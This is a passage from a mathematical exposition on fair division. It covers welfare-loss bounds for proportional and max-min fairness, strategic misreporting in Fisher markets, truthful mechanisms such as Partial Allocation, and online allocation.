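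Finding the greatest total in an enlarged set is a knapsack problem, which means packing as much value as possible into a limited capacity. Here the capacity is n, and each unit of value for player i takes up 1/vᵢ units of capacity. Value takes up the least capacity for the players with the highest PF values, so the best packing raises players to 1 in descending order of PF value until the capacity runs out. At most one player ends up with a value strictly between 0 and 1.

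For Ann and Ben, the capacity is 2. Raising Ann to 1 uses 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 of it, and the remaining 0.67 raises Ben to 0.33. The total is 1.33 instead of the 1.30 possible with their actual goods, so the loss is 6.25% in the enlarged set instead of 3.8%.

To get the general limit, let uᵢ be the players' values when the total is greatest, and let S be that total. Then

Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ ≥ S²/n and Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ)vᵢ ≥ (n − S)/n.

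The left inequality comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives S² ≤ (Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ)·(Σᵢ uᵢ/vᵢ), where the last factor is at most n. The right one holds because proportionality makes every vᵢ at least 1/n, and no uᵢ is more than 1. The two left sides add up to the PF total. Adding the inequalities and dividing by S therefore gives

PF total / S ≥ (S + n/S − 1)/n ≥ (2√n − 1)/n,

since S + n/S is smallest at S = √n. This is essentially the derivation in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, by Yifeng Cao, Yichuan Ding and Daniel Granot.

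Proportional fairness gives up no total welfare when every player has the same PF value v. In that case, the PF condition becomes Σᵢ uᵢ ≤ n·v, so no other allocation has a greater total.

### Specialists and generalists

The limit is reached exactly only when two conditions hold. The rule that maximises the sum must give √n players their greatest possible value and everyone else nothing. Proportional fairness must leave those √n players equally well off and give everyone else the minimum of 1/n.

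We can build this situation from ordinary goods whenever n is a perfect square, n = k². There are k goods and k specialists, each of whom wants a different good and no other. The remaining n − k players are generalists who like all the goods equally, so each good is worth 1/k to each of them.

With four players, there are two goods, two specialists and two generalists. The players have 4 tokens between them, so each good costs 2. Each specialist buys half of her good. The generalists buy the other two halves, so each gets half a good, worth 0.25 to her.

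| Player | Greatest sum | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in good 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Specialist in good 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| First generalist | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Second generalist | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Total | 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Proportional fairness loses 25% of the greatest total, exactly the limit for four players. Max-min fairness loses a third.

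For any k, each good costs k tokens. A specialist gets 1/k of her good, and a generalist gets 1/k of a good, worth 1/k² = 1/n. The total under proportional fairness is 2 − 1/k, while the greatest possible total is k. With a hundred players, the greatest-sum rule gives ten specialists everything they want and ninety generalists nothing, for a total of 10. Proportional fairness gives each specialist 0.1 and each generalist 0.01, for a total of 1.9.

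Every rule that guarantees proportionality, meaning that each player gets at least 1/n of her total value, loses at least 81% in this example. The generalists already get exactly that minimum, and the total can be raised only by moving goods from them to the specialists. With a hundred players, proportional fairness never loses more than 81%, so proportionality accounts for its entire worst-case loss. Its other guarantees, such as freedom from envy and the core property, add nothing to that loss.

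Nicosia and colleagues credit Ioannis Caragiannis and coauthors with introducing the price of fairness into fair division. Caragiannis's group compared the highest possible total welfare with the highest total among all allocations that meet a criterion such as proportionality or envy-freeness. The 2011 version instead measures the loss from one particular fair allocation.

### The exact limits

If √n isn't a whole number, the 2011 limit is slightly too high. For the greatest total to be √n, one player would then need a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inequalities can't all hold with equality in that case, because this player would need two PF values at once, a specialist's 1/√n for the part of her value that counts towards the greatest total and a generalist's 1/n for the rest.

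*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* works out the exact limit for every n. From three players up, the worst case again consists of specialists and generalists. With s goods and s specialists, each good costs n/s tokens, so a specialist gets s/n and a generalist gets 1/n. The greatest total is s, and the loss is

1 − 1/s − (s − 1)/n.

The exact limit is the largest loss that any whole number s can produce. Let k be √n rounded down. The worst s is k if n is at most k(k + 1), and k + 1 if n is larger. The limit for n ≥ 3 is therefore

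1 − 1/k − (k − 1)/n if n ≤ k(k + 1), and
1 − 1/(k + 1) − k/n if n > k(k + 1).

With six players, for example, the loss is 33.3% with either two or three specialists, while the 2011 formula gives a limit of 35.0%. The relative gap between the two limits has a local peak whenever n is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, as 6 is (2 × 3).

In Massoulié's network with two links and three users, proportional fairness gives a total data rate of 1.67, compared with a maximum of 2. This loss of 16.7% is the largest possible for three players.

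The formula with s specialists gives a loss of zero for two players, whether s is 1 or 2, so the worst case for two players must have a different form. Suppose Ann wants only good A, and Ben values A at about 0.73 and B at about 0.27. The greatest-sum rule gives A to Ann and B to Ben, for values of 1 and 0.27. Proportional fairness gives Ann about 68% of A and Ben the rest of A and all of B, for values of 0.68 and 0.5. The total falls from about 1.27 to 1.18. Ben's exact value for A is √3 − 1, which makes the loss (2 − √3)/4, or about 6.7%, of the greatest total. This is the largest possible loss for two players when the utility set is convex and their greatest values are equal.

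In this example too, Ben gets exactly half of his total value. So for every number of players, no rule that guarantees proportionality has a smaller worst-case loss than proportional fairness.

### Two players with linear valuations

Cole and colleagues had already proved that, for two players with linear valuations, the PF total is at least (2√3 + 3)/(4√3) ≈ 0.933 of the greatest possible total, a loss of at most 6.7%. They needed this result for their work on truthful mechanisms, but the argument doesn't involve truthfulness.

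Suppose we list the goods by the ratio of Ann's value to Ben's, highest first. Every Pareto optimal allocation gives Ann the goods up to some point in the list and Ben the rest, possibly splitting the good at that point. The PF allocation and the greatest-sum allocation each have such a point. Suppose the PF point comes first (otherwise, swap the players). The two points divide the list into three groups. Both rules give Ann group 1 and Ben group 3, but proportional fairness gives group 2 to Ben, while the greatest-sum rule gives it to Ann.

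Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be Ann's values for the groups, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ Ben's. In the running example, group 1 is five sixths of good A, group 2 is the remaining sixth and group 3 is good B.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Only group 2 changes hands, so the loss is

(a₂ − b₂) / (a₁ + a₂ + b₃).

The loss can be large only if group 2 is worth a lot to Ann and much less to Ben. But proportional fairness then leaves group 2 with Ben only if Ann is already well off, so the greatest possible total is also large and the percentage loss is small.

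Let r = a₂/b₂, which is more than 1 if there is any loss. Group 1 comes earlier in the list, so a₁ ≥ r·b₁. Ann's values add up to 1, so r·(b₁ + b₂) ≤ 1, and therefore b₃ ≥ 1 − 1/r.

The PF condition gives a further inequality. Moving group 2 from Ben to Ann can't bring her a larger percentage gain than his percentage loss, so

a₂/a₁ ≤ b₂/(b₂ + b₃).

Since a₂ = r·b₂, this means a₁ ≥ r·(b₂ + b₃) = r·(1 − b₁). Adding a₁ ≥ r·b₁ gives 2a₁ ≥ r, so Ann's PF value is at least r/2. Group 2 is then worth at most 1 − r/2 to her, so b₂ = a₂/r is at most 1/r − ½.

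If we put the lower limits for a₁ and b₃ into the formula for the loss, the result increases with b₂. Setting b₂ to its upper limit shows that the loss is at most

(r − 1)(2 − r) / (2(2r − 1)).

In the running example, r = 1.5, so this limit is 6.25%, as in the knapsack calculation. The limit is greatest at r = (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.37, where it equals (2 − √3)/4 ≈ 6.7%. It is small when r is close to 1, because reassigning group 2 hardly changes total welfare, and when r is close to 2, because group 2 has to be tiny.

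### Comparison with max-min fairness

The 2011 paper also gave a limit for max-min fairness, 1 − 4n/(n + 1)², which is exact for every n when the players' greatest values are equal.

| Players | PF, 2011 limit | PF, exact limit | Max-min, exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

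With a hundred players, proportional fairness always keeps at least 19% of the greatest total, and max-min fairness can keep as little as 4%.

When n is odd, a mix of specialists and generalists is also the worst case for max-min fairness, but slightly more than half of the players must be specialists. With five specialists and four generalists, the greatest possible total welfare is 5. Max-min fairness gives every player 0.2, for a total of 1.8 and a loss of 64%. A generalist needs a whole good to reach 0.2, so the generalists receive four fifths of the supply, though they get little value from it. Proportional fairness gives each specialist 0.56 and each generalist 0.11, for a loss of 36%.

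These are worst cases, so they don't determine which rule gives the greater total in a particular problem. For two players, Nicosia and colleagues show that proportional fairness never gives a smaller total than max-min fairness. If max-min fairness raises the worse-off player above her value under proportional fairness, the other player loses at least as large a percentage as she gains. The other player also starts from a higher value, so the loss is at least as large in absolute terms.

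With three players, this can fail. Suppose the PF values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the only alternative, apart from mixtures and waste, is 0.22, 0.32 and 0.88. The percentage changes are +10, −20 and +10, which add up to zero, so the original allocation is proportionally fair. The alternative is max-min fair because its smallest value is higher, and its total is also higher, at 1.42 compared with 1.40.

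### Unequal greatest values

If the values have a common unit that shouldn't be rescaled, such as years of life, the loss can be much larger.

Suppose nine players share a single good. One values it at 10 and each of the others values it at 1. Proportional fairness gives every player a ninth of the good, for a total welfare of 18/9 = 2. Giving the whole good to the first player would produce 10, so proportional fairness loses 80% of the possible welfare. If all nine players had valued the good equally, there would have been no loss.

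*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives an exact limit on the share of total welfare lost for every list of the players' greatest values. For nine players, the limit is 44% if all the greatest values are equal, about 52% if one is twice as large as the others, and 80% if one is ten times as large. The single good is therefore the worst case for that last list. As one player's greatest value grows relative to the others', the limit approaches 1 − 1/n, or 89% for nine players.

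The loss cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, because proportional fairness gives every player at least 1/n of her greatest value. The PF total is therefore at least 1/n of the sum of these greatest values, and no allocation can have a total above that sum. The 2011 paper gave a looser formula for unequal greatest values, which for nine players peaks at 89.7%, slightly above the limit of 88.9%.

Max-min fairness has the same overall limit of 1 − 1/n if it compares each player's value with her own greatest value. It also splits the good equally when there is only one.

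### Without convexity

Nicosia and colleagues prove the limit of 1 − 1/n for utility sets of any shape, as long as a PF allocation exists. The lower limits for players with equal greatest values also hold for any such set, because their proofs use only the PF condition and those values.

Their packing example with two large items and many tiny ones comes arbitrarily close to the limit for two players. The proportionally fair packing holds one large item and the tiny ones, which together fill little more than half of the space. Packing both large items would fill all of it, so the loss is almost 50%.

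Max-min fairness can lose almost all of the total welfare in such problems. In the other example, which has no PF allocation, the outcomes might have values (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.02). Max-min fairness chooses the second, and the total falls from 1 to 0.03.

Nicosia and colleagues call the most extreme examples pathological because these combine items that fill nearly all of the space with items that fill almost none. They therefore recalculate the limits for problems in which no item is larger than a fraction α of the space. If α is at most a half, every fair rule they study loses at most α. For example, if no item takes up more than a tenth of the space, the loss is at most 10%, because a Pareto optimal packing can't leave a tenth of the space empty while somebody still has an item to add.

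### Losses in practice

In the airline study by Bertsimas and colleagues, the loss was 7% or 23%, depending on whether they counted flights or passengers. In theory, the loss with four airlines can be at most 25% if every airline has the same maximum possible savings, and at most 75% if those maximums can differ by any amount.

According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) modelled the US heart transplant system and found a smaller welfare loss from proportional fairness than from max-min fairness. The paper also cites a 2014 study by Dickerson and coauthors, which showed that fairness reduces total welfare only slightly in the standard model of kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors swap them. That study used its own definitions of fairness, so its result is better evidence about kidney exchange than about proportional fairness.

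In Moulin's example of two sinking boats, proportional fairness gives up 13% of total welfare, far below the limit of 81% for a hundred people with equal greatest values.

Such gaps arise partly because the worst case requires a precise mix of players. The table shows the loss for a hundred players as the number of specialists and goods varies.

| Specialists | Generalists | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 49% |
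| 10 | 90 | 81% |
| 50 | 50 | 49% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

When specialists are common, most of the goods go to people who value them highly under either rule. With only two specialists and two goods, a generalist values each good half as much as its specialist does, so giving it to the generalist instead loses less welfare.

When many players want the same things, the possible loss is also smaller than the limit for that number of players. Suppose that 50 people have Ann's valuation and 50 have Ben's. If the valuations are homogeneous and concave, each group does as well as a single player with weight 50, so the PF total is still 1.25, the greatest total is still 1.30, and the loss is still 3.8%. In general, if the players form m groups of equal size and everyone in a group has the same valuation, the limit for m players applies. For example, a hundred people divided equally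 among four valuations can lose at most 25%.

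## The proportionally fair value as a benchmark

All of these results assume that the divider knows everyone's true valuations. In practice he has to ask the players for them, and under proportional fairness a player can gain by lying. Researchers therefore often use the proportionally fair (PF) values as a target and ask how close other mechanisms can bring each player to her PF value.

### How Ben can gain by lying

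Ben truly values good A at 0.6 and good B at 0.4. Suppose he reports 0.88 and 0.12 instead, while Ann truthfully reports 0.9 and 0.1. Ann still has the stronger relative interest in A, so she buys only A, and Ben buys all of B and some of A. For Ben to want both goods, the prices must be in the ratio 0.88 to 0.12. The prices total 2 tokens, so A costs 1.76 and B costs 0.24.

Ann's token now buys 1/1.76 ≈ 57% of A. Ben gets the other 43% and all of B, which gives him a true value of 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 ≈ 0.66 instead of 0.5. Ann's value falls from 0.75 to 0.51.

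The lie works because Ben is the only buyer of B. He gets all of it either way, but by claiming that it is nearly worthless to him, he pays 0.24 tokens for it instead of 0.8, which leaves him 0.76 tokens to spend on A. If B seems to do little for Ben, he looks badly off, so a bit more of A looks like a large percentage gain for him. He benefits from exaggerating his interest in the good that Ann also wants and playing down his interest in the one he would get anyway.

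The table shows what happens with other reports. Ben's two reported values always add up to 1.

| Reported value of A | Price of A | Price of B | Ben's part of A | Ben's part of B | Ben's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (true) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 17% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 29% | 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 38% | 100% | 0.63 |
| 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 43% | 100% | 0.66 |
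| 0.92 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 56% | 0% | 0.33 |

In the last row, Ben exaggerates so much that he claims a stronger relative interest in A than Ann does. She therefore gets B, and he ends up worse off than if he had told the truth. To gain by lying, he needs a fairly good idea of what Ann will report. Ann can't gain by lying if Ben is honest, because any report above 0.6 for A gets her the same 5/6 of A, and a lower one gets her less than she has now.

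### How much a liar can gain

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, measure a player's incentive to lie by the largest factor by which she can raise her value by lying while the other reports stay fixed. They prove that this factor, the incentive ratio, is at most 2 in a market where the goods are substitutes for every player, as they are when valuations are linear.

The proof compares the liar's new bundle with the truthful prices. It divides the goods into those that her lie makes cheaper and those that it doesn't.

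- She spends at most 1 token on the goods that don't become cheaper. At the truthful prices, which are no higher, those purchases would also cost at most 1 token.
- The other players spend at least as much on the cheaper goods as they did before. At the truthful prices, which are higher, what they now hold of these goods would cost at least that much too. The supply is fixed, so what is left for the liar would cost no more than she originally spent on these goods, which is at most 1 token.

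Her new bundle would therefore cost at most 2 tokens at the truthful prices, and any bundle is worth to her at most her PF value times its cost in tokens. Ben's bundle of 43% of A and all of B would cost about 1.32 tokens at prices of 1.2 and 0.8, so he gains 32%.

With equal budgets, Chen and colleagues lower the limit to 2 − 1/n, which is 1.5 for two players. An example from Brânzei and colleagues approaches this limit. One player wants only the first of two goods, and the other values both at 0.5. If the second player claims to have almost no interest in the second good, she still gets all of it, plus nearly half of the first, which raises her value from 0.5 to nearly 0.75.

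*Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) shows that the gains from misreporting vanish under a large-market assumption, but a large number of players isn't enough by itself. Bei and colleagues give an example that works for any number of players. With ten players, the first values three goods at 10, 9 and 0, and the other nine value them at 0, 1 and 9. If everyone is honest, the first player spends her token on the first good and gets a value of 10. If she pretends not to care about it, its price drops almost to zero, and her token buys nearly all of the second good as well. Her value rises to almost 19. Adding more players like the other nine doesn't change this, because she is still the only one who wants the first good and so controls its price.

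Chen and colleagues find that lying can multiply a player's value by at most about 1.445 for Cobb-Douglas valuations and 2 for Leontief valuations, if players must report a valuation from the same family. If valuations aren't homogeneous, there may be no limit. In their example of a market with a concave valuation made of nearly straight segments, a player with 1% of the money can raise her value from 0.01 to at least 0.5 by lying.

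They also simulated markets with 10 to 30 players and random valuations, and tried 1,000 random false reports in each. No lie gained a player more than 15%, and in some markets none gained anything. This probably understates how much a player can gain by lying, because one who knew the other players' reports could choose her lie as carefully as Ben did.

### When everyone lies

If Ben can lie, so can everybody else, so it is natural to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only her own. (This is different from Nash's bargaining solution.) Ann and Ben have an equilibrium in which both report 0.9 and 0.1, provided that the divider breaks ties in favour of Ben's true tastes. Ben then gets about 0.67 and Ann 0.5. The geometric mean of their values is √(0.5 × 0.67) ≈ 0.58, which is 6% below the 0.61 of the PF allocation.

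Brânzei and colleagues prove that for linear valuations an equilibrium never reduces the n-th root of the product of true values by more than a factor of 2. Let cᵢ be the cost of player i's true PF bundle at the equilibrium prices. Suppose she instead reported her true values for the goods in that bundle and zero for all others. When one player changes her report, the price increases add up to at most 1 token, which is her whole budget. Her PF bundle would then cost at most 1 + cᵢ, so she could secure at least 1/(1 + cᵢ) of her PF value. Since she can't gain by switching at an equilibrium, she must already get at least that much. The costs cᵢ add up to at most n, so the players' ratios of PF value to equilibrium value add up to at most 2n. The average ratio is therefore at most 2, and the geometric mean can't exceed the average.

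The worst case known to Brânzei and colleagues loses a factor of about 1.445. With Leontief valuations, the loss can reach a factor of n. They suggest a different mechanism, Trading Post, in which players don't report valuations. Each player divides her tokens among the goods, and the bidders for a good share it in proportion to their bids. With Leontief valuations, the equilibria of Trading Post can come arbitrarily close to the greatest product. A player can affect the price of a good only by spending on it, so she gains nothing from false claims about other goods.

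A guarantee about the product of utilities can hold even when one person loses almost everything. In a 100-player market from a family described by Brânzei and colleagues, one player wants only good 1. Another 97 each have a favourite good of their own and a minute interest in good 1. They understate how much they value their favourites, buy them for about 0.02 tokens each and spend the rest of their money on good 1. The last two players share a good they both want. These reports form an equilibrium in which the first player gets about 1% of good 1, whereas proportional fairness would have given her all of it. The others lose nothing, so the geometric mean of utilities falls by less than 5%.

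### Scoring a mechanism

Cole and colleagues therefore look at each player separately. An instance is a particular set of players, goods and true valuations. If a mechanism produces the allocation x in an instance whose PF allocation is x*, its score is the smallest value of

vᵢ(x) / vᵢ(x*)

over all players and all instances. A mechanism with a score of 0.4 guarantees everybody at least 40% of her PF value. The denominator is never zero and doesn't depend on which PF allocation we choose, because the PF values are positive and unique.

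The score is scale-free. If we multiply Ben's valuation by ten, x* stays the same, and both the numerator and the denominator of his ratio become ten times as large.

A good score implies several other guarantees. Suppose that every player has at least a fraction ρ of her PF value. Then for any alternative x′,

Σᵢ vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x) ≤ (1/ρ)·Σᵢ vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x*) ≤ n/ρ,

so the average ratio of new value to old is at most 1/ρ instead of 1. Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022), in *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions*, call an allocation α-proportionally fair if this average never exceeds α. They show that the n-th root of the product is then at least 1/α of its maximum, and that the core property holds up to a factor of α.

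None of these implications holds in reverse. In the market with 100 players, the product was close to its maximum even though one player had about 1% of her PF value. An average has the same weakness, since one ratio close to 100 among a hundred players raises the average by only about 1.

A mechanism with a score of ρ guarantees at least ρ times the total welfare of the PF allocation. For two players with linear valuations and totals scaled to 1, the PF allocation loses at most 6.7% of the maximum total welfare, so a mechanism with a score of ¾ would always reach about 70% of that maximum. A mechanism that maximises total welfare has a score of zero, because it can leave a player with nothing.

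The simplest truthful mechanism is the equal split, which ignores all reports, so no player can gain by lying. Under homogeneous valuations it gives each player 1/n of her value for all the goods, and her PF value can't exceed that total, so its score is at least 1/n. It can't guarantee more, because when n players each want a different good, proportional fairness gives every player everything she wants and the equal split gives her 1/n of it.

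With a hundred players, that guarantee is 1%. Lying in the earlier example also left the first player with about 1%, so in the worst case the PF rule with strategic players does hardly better than the equal split. Brânzei and colleagues show that it can't do worse, because every equilibrium of the PF rule satisfies proportionality.

### The limit for truthful mechanisms

How high could a truthful mechanism score? Cole and colleagues prove that with n players none can guarantee more than

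(n + 1)/(2n),

even if all valuations are linear. This is ¾ for two players, and it approaches ½ as n grows.

A player with no favourite good needs a lot of goods to reach her PF value, so a mechanism with a high score has to give her a large part of everything. A player who does have a favourite can then pretend to have none, and get a large part of her favourite and much else.

The proof uses three instances, each with two players and 102 goods. Good 1 may be the first player's favourite, good 2 may be the second player's, and the other 100 goods are extras. A player with a favourite values it at 101 and every other good at 1. A player without a favourite values every good at 1.

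| Instance | First player | Second player | PF values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No favourite | Favourite is good 2 | 101 and 101 |
| 2 | Favourite is good 1 | No favourite | 101 and 101 |
| 3 | Favourite is good 1 | Favourite is good 2 | 151 and 151 |

In instance 1, the PF allocation gives good 2 to the second player and the other 101 goods to the first. In instance 3, each player gets her favourite and half of the extras.

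Suppose a truthful mechanism guaranteed 80%. In instance 1, the first player must get a value of at least 80.8. At most 1 of this can come from good 2, so at least 79.8 comes from the other 101 goods, and she gets at least 79% of each on average. Each player values those goods equally, so assume for now that she gets the same fraction of each, including good 1.

In instance 3, if the first player claims to have no favourite, the reports are the same as in instance 1, so she receives 79% of good 1 and of each extra. Good 1 is really worth 101 to her, so this bundle is worth 0.79 × 201 ≈ 159. A truthful mechanism must give her at least as much when she is honest. By the same argument with instance 2, it must also give the second player at least about 159. The two players' values would then add up to at least about 318, but in instance 3 they can add up to at most 101 + 101 + 100 = 302. So no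 truthful mechanism can guarantee 80%.

We still need to justify the assumption about equal fractions, since a mechanism might treat good 1 differently just because it is first on the list. If so, we can run the mechanism on every relabelling of the goods, translate the results back and average the allocations. With linear valuations, a player's value for the average allocation is the average of her values for the individual allocations. The averaged mechanism is therefore still truthful, has at least the same score and treats identical goods alike.

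For n players, there are n possible favourites and kn extras, where k is large. A favourite is worth kn + 1 to its player, and every other good is worth 1. In instance i, for i from 1 to n, every player except player i has a favourite. In instance n + 1, every player has a favourite.

In instance i, the PF allocation gives the other players their favourites and gives player i the remaining kn + 1 goods. If the mechanism guarantees a fraction ρ, she must receive at least a fraction

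σ = ρ − (n − 1)/(kn + 1)

of each of these goods, because the others' favourites can contribute at most n − 1 to her value. In instance n + 1, she could claim to have no favourite and get at least σ·(kn + 1) from good i and σ·kn from the extras. Truthfulness requires that honesty gives her at least this much. This holds for all n players, and their values can add up to at most n(kn + 1) + kn, so

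σ·(2kn + 1) ≤ kn + k + 1.

As k grows, σ approaches ρ, and dividing both sides by 2kn + 1 leaves ρ ≤ (n + 1)/(2n).

| Players | Equal split guarantees | Upper limit for truthful mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |

That is a wide gap for large n, and Cole and colleagues close most of it with their Partial Allocation mechanism.

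Allowing players to gain something by lying raises the limit. If a false report can multiply a player's value by at most r, she must get at least 1/r as much from being honest in instance n + 1 as she would from lying, so the limit becomes r times as high. Bei and colleagues use the same instances to show that no deterministic mechanism with an incentive ratio of r can guarantee more than r/2 for every number of players. If nobody can gain more than 20% by lying, for example, such a mechanism can guarantee at most 60%. At r = 2 the limit is 100%, which the PF rule reaches when everyone is honest.

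### Is this the right target?

One alternative is to compare each player's value with her fair share, 1/n of her value for all the goods. The equal split meets this target, so a division can meet it without any of the gains that players could make by exchanging goods.

The fair share still matters, because a good PF score doesn't guarantee it. Ben's PF value is 0.5, the same as his fair share, so if he received only 75% of it, he would have 0.375 and would prefer the equal split. Anyone who thinks players are entitled to an equal split should require a mechanism to give each player at least their fair share and at least some fraction of their PF value.

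Total welfare is the other obvious target, but it requires a common unit for measuring players' values. Cole and colleagues cite work from 2010 and 2011 on maximising the sum after scaling everyone's total to 1. With no limit on the number of players and goods, no truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the greatest sum. A truthful mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of the PF values, which makes them more useful for telling good mechanisms from bad ones, though not fairer. The PF values also face the same objections as the rule itself, such as that it ignores real differences in how much a good helps each player.

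Another weakness is that the score depends only on the worst case. The impossibility proof needs goods that one player values a hundred times as much as the rest, and few real problems are like that. The equal split has a score of 50% for two players, but it gives Ann 67% of her PF value and Ben all of his.

### Goods that arrive one at a time

PF values are also a useful target when the divider doesn't know which goods will arrive later. A food bank, for example, has to hand out each day's donations before it knows what will arrive tomorrow. Suppose goods arrive one at a time, players honestly reveal their values for each good when it arrives, and the divider must immediately and permanently divide it among them. With perfect foresight, the divider could have achieved the PF allocation for the whole sequence.

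Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* that maximising the sum is easy in this setting, because each good goes to whoever values it most. Maximising the product is much harder, since who should get today's good depends on who will be hard to satisfy later. They prove that without any information about the future, no method can guarantee more than on the order of 1/n of the greatest geometric mean, and an equal split already guarantees 1/n.

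If the divider has a single rough prediction for each player, of her value for all the goods together, the loss grows only with the logarithm of n. The method in the 2020 paper splits half of every good equally. It allocates the other half where it produces the greatest proportional gain, counting what each player can still expect from the equal half. If the method didn't count that expected value, a player who has received nothing so far would get large amounts of goods she hardly wants.

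*The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) has a short proof that such a method comes close to meeting the PF condition. Scale everyone's total to 1, start each player with a value of 1/n, and let the goods arrive in tiny portions. Each portion goes to the player with the highest ratio of her value for it to her value so far. The sum of the logarithms then grows at least as fast as it would if the portion went to anyone else. Adding up over all the portions shows that, for any alternative x′,

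Σᵢ vᵢ(x′)/vᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ log(vᵢ(x)/(1/n)) ≤ n·log(n + 1),

where vᵢ(x) includes the starting value and the last step holds because nobody ends with more than 1 + 1/n. The average ratio is therefore at most log(n + 1). Providing the starting values takes half of every good, which doubles the limit. For a hundred players it comes to about 9.2, compared with 1 for a true PF allocation.

The same paper gives the best possible guarantees for other aims when the totals are known. The loss factor grows roughly as log n for the product and √n for max-min fairness. For the product, Huang and colleagues use no predictions, but their loss also grows with the logarithm of how far the players' totals differ.

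These are worst cases, in which the goods arrive in the least favorable order. If arrivals are random, the divider can do far better with a simpler rule. *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studies PACE, which gives each good whole to the player whose value would rise by the largest proportion. PACE needs no predictions and sets nothing aside. When the goods are independent draws from one distribution, each player's average value per good converges to her PF value, so every player's ratio approaches 1.

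The example of Ann and Ben shows why. Suppose that A and B arrive as thousands of small portions in random order. The rule gives Ann a portion of A whenever 0.9 divided by her value so far exceeds 0.6 divided by Ben's, that is, whenever her value is less than 1.5 times his. It gives Ben each portion of B unless Ann's value is less than a quarter of his. The rule therefore keeps moving the ratio of Ann's value to Ben's towards 1.5, which is the ratio of their PF values, 0.75 and 0.5.

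Yang and colleagues propose the rule for platforms that direct blood donors to hospitals and blood banks. The platform would recommend to each donor the compatible recipient whose total so far would rise by the largest percentage. A platform that only maximised the chance of a donation might keep sending donors to the same few recipients.

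## Truthful mechanisms that approach the benchmark

The equal split is truthful, but it can leave a player with only 1/n of her PF value. Cole and colleagues found a truthful mechanism that gives every player at least 1/e (about 37%) of her PF value, however many players there are. They call it Partial Allocation because each player receives only part of her PF bundle and the divider discards the rest.

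### Partial Allocation

The mechanism has three steps.

1. The players report their valuations, and the divider computes the PF allocation x*.
2. For each player i, he computes the PF allocation x₋ᵢ that the others would have if she were absent.
3. Player i keeps a fraction fᵢ of every good in her PF bundle, where

fᵢ = Πₖ≠ᵢ vₖ(x*) / Πₖ≠ᵢ vₖ(x₋ᵢ).

The numerator is the product of the other players' values when she takes part, and the denominator is the same product when she doesn't, so she keeps less the more her presence lowers that product.

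The fraction is never more than 1. If player i left, the others could still keep their bundles from x*. The allocation x₋ᵢ maximizes the product of their values without her, so that product is at least as large at x₋ᵢ as at x*. The mechanism therefore never hands out more than x* does.

Without Ben, Ann would have everything, for a value of 1. With him, her value is 0.75, so Ben keeps 0.75 of his bundle. Without Ann, Ben's value would rise from 0.5 to 1, so Ann keeps half of hers. Ann ends up with a value of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and Ben with 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. When two players each value all the goods together at 1, each always ends up with the product of the two PF values.

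This result is poor for both in this example, since the equal split would give each 0.5. The mechanism discards 46% of good A and a quarter of good B.

### Why lying doesn't help

Because valuations are homogeneous, keeping a fraction fᵢ of a bundle means keeping the same fraction of its value. Player i's final value is therefore

fᵢ·vᵢ(x*) = [vᵢ(x*)·Πₖ≠ᵢ vₖ(x*)] / Πₖ≠ᵢ vₖ(x₋ᵢ).

Her report has no effect on the denominator, which is calculated from a division without her. The numerator is her true value multiplied by the others' reported values. If she is honest, the divider picks the allocation that maximizes this product. If she lies, he may pick another allocation, but its product can't be greater. This holds whatever the others report.

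Under plain proportional fairness, Ben could raise his value from 0.5 to 0.66 by reporting 0.88 and 0.12. The same lie lowers Ann's value to 0.51, so under Partial Allocation Ben keeps 51% of his larger bundle. He ends up with a value of about 0.34, instead of the 0.375 he would get by reporting truthfully.

When players can pay, economists have a standard way to make honesty worthwhile, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It picks the allocation with the greatest sum of values and charges each player for the value that her presence costs the others. Partial Allocation does the same with logarithms of values. Taking the logarithm of player i's final value gives

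log vᵢ(x*) − [Σₖ≠ᵢ log vₖ(x₋ᵢ) − Σₖ≠ᵢ log vₖ(x*)].

The bracketed term is the other agents' loss, and the mechanism penalizes the agent for it by discarding some of her goods. In these units, Ann's penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and Ben's is log(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

Discarded goods can serve in place of money because the players' valuations are homogeneous. Throwing away half of any bundle lowers the logarithm of its value by log 2, whatever units the player uses. Cole and colleagues point out that real money would be harder to use, because the divider would first have to find out how much each player's value was worth in money.

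### The 1/e guarantee

The allocation x₋ᵢ is one of the alternatives to x*, and it gives player i nothing. By the PF condition, the other players' ratios therefore satisfy

Σₖ≠ᵢ vₖ(x₋ᵢ)/vₖ(x*) ≤ n.

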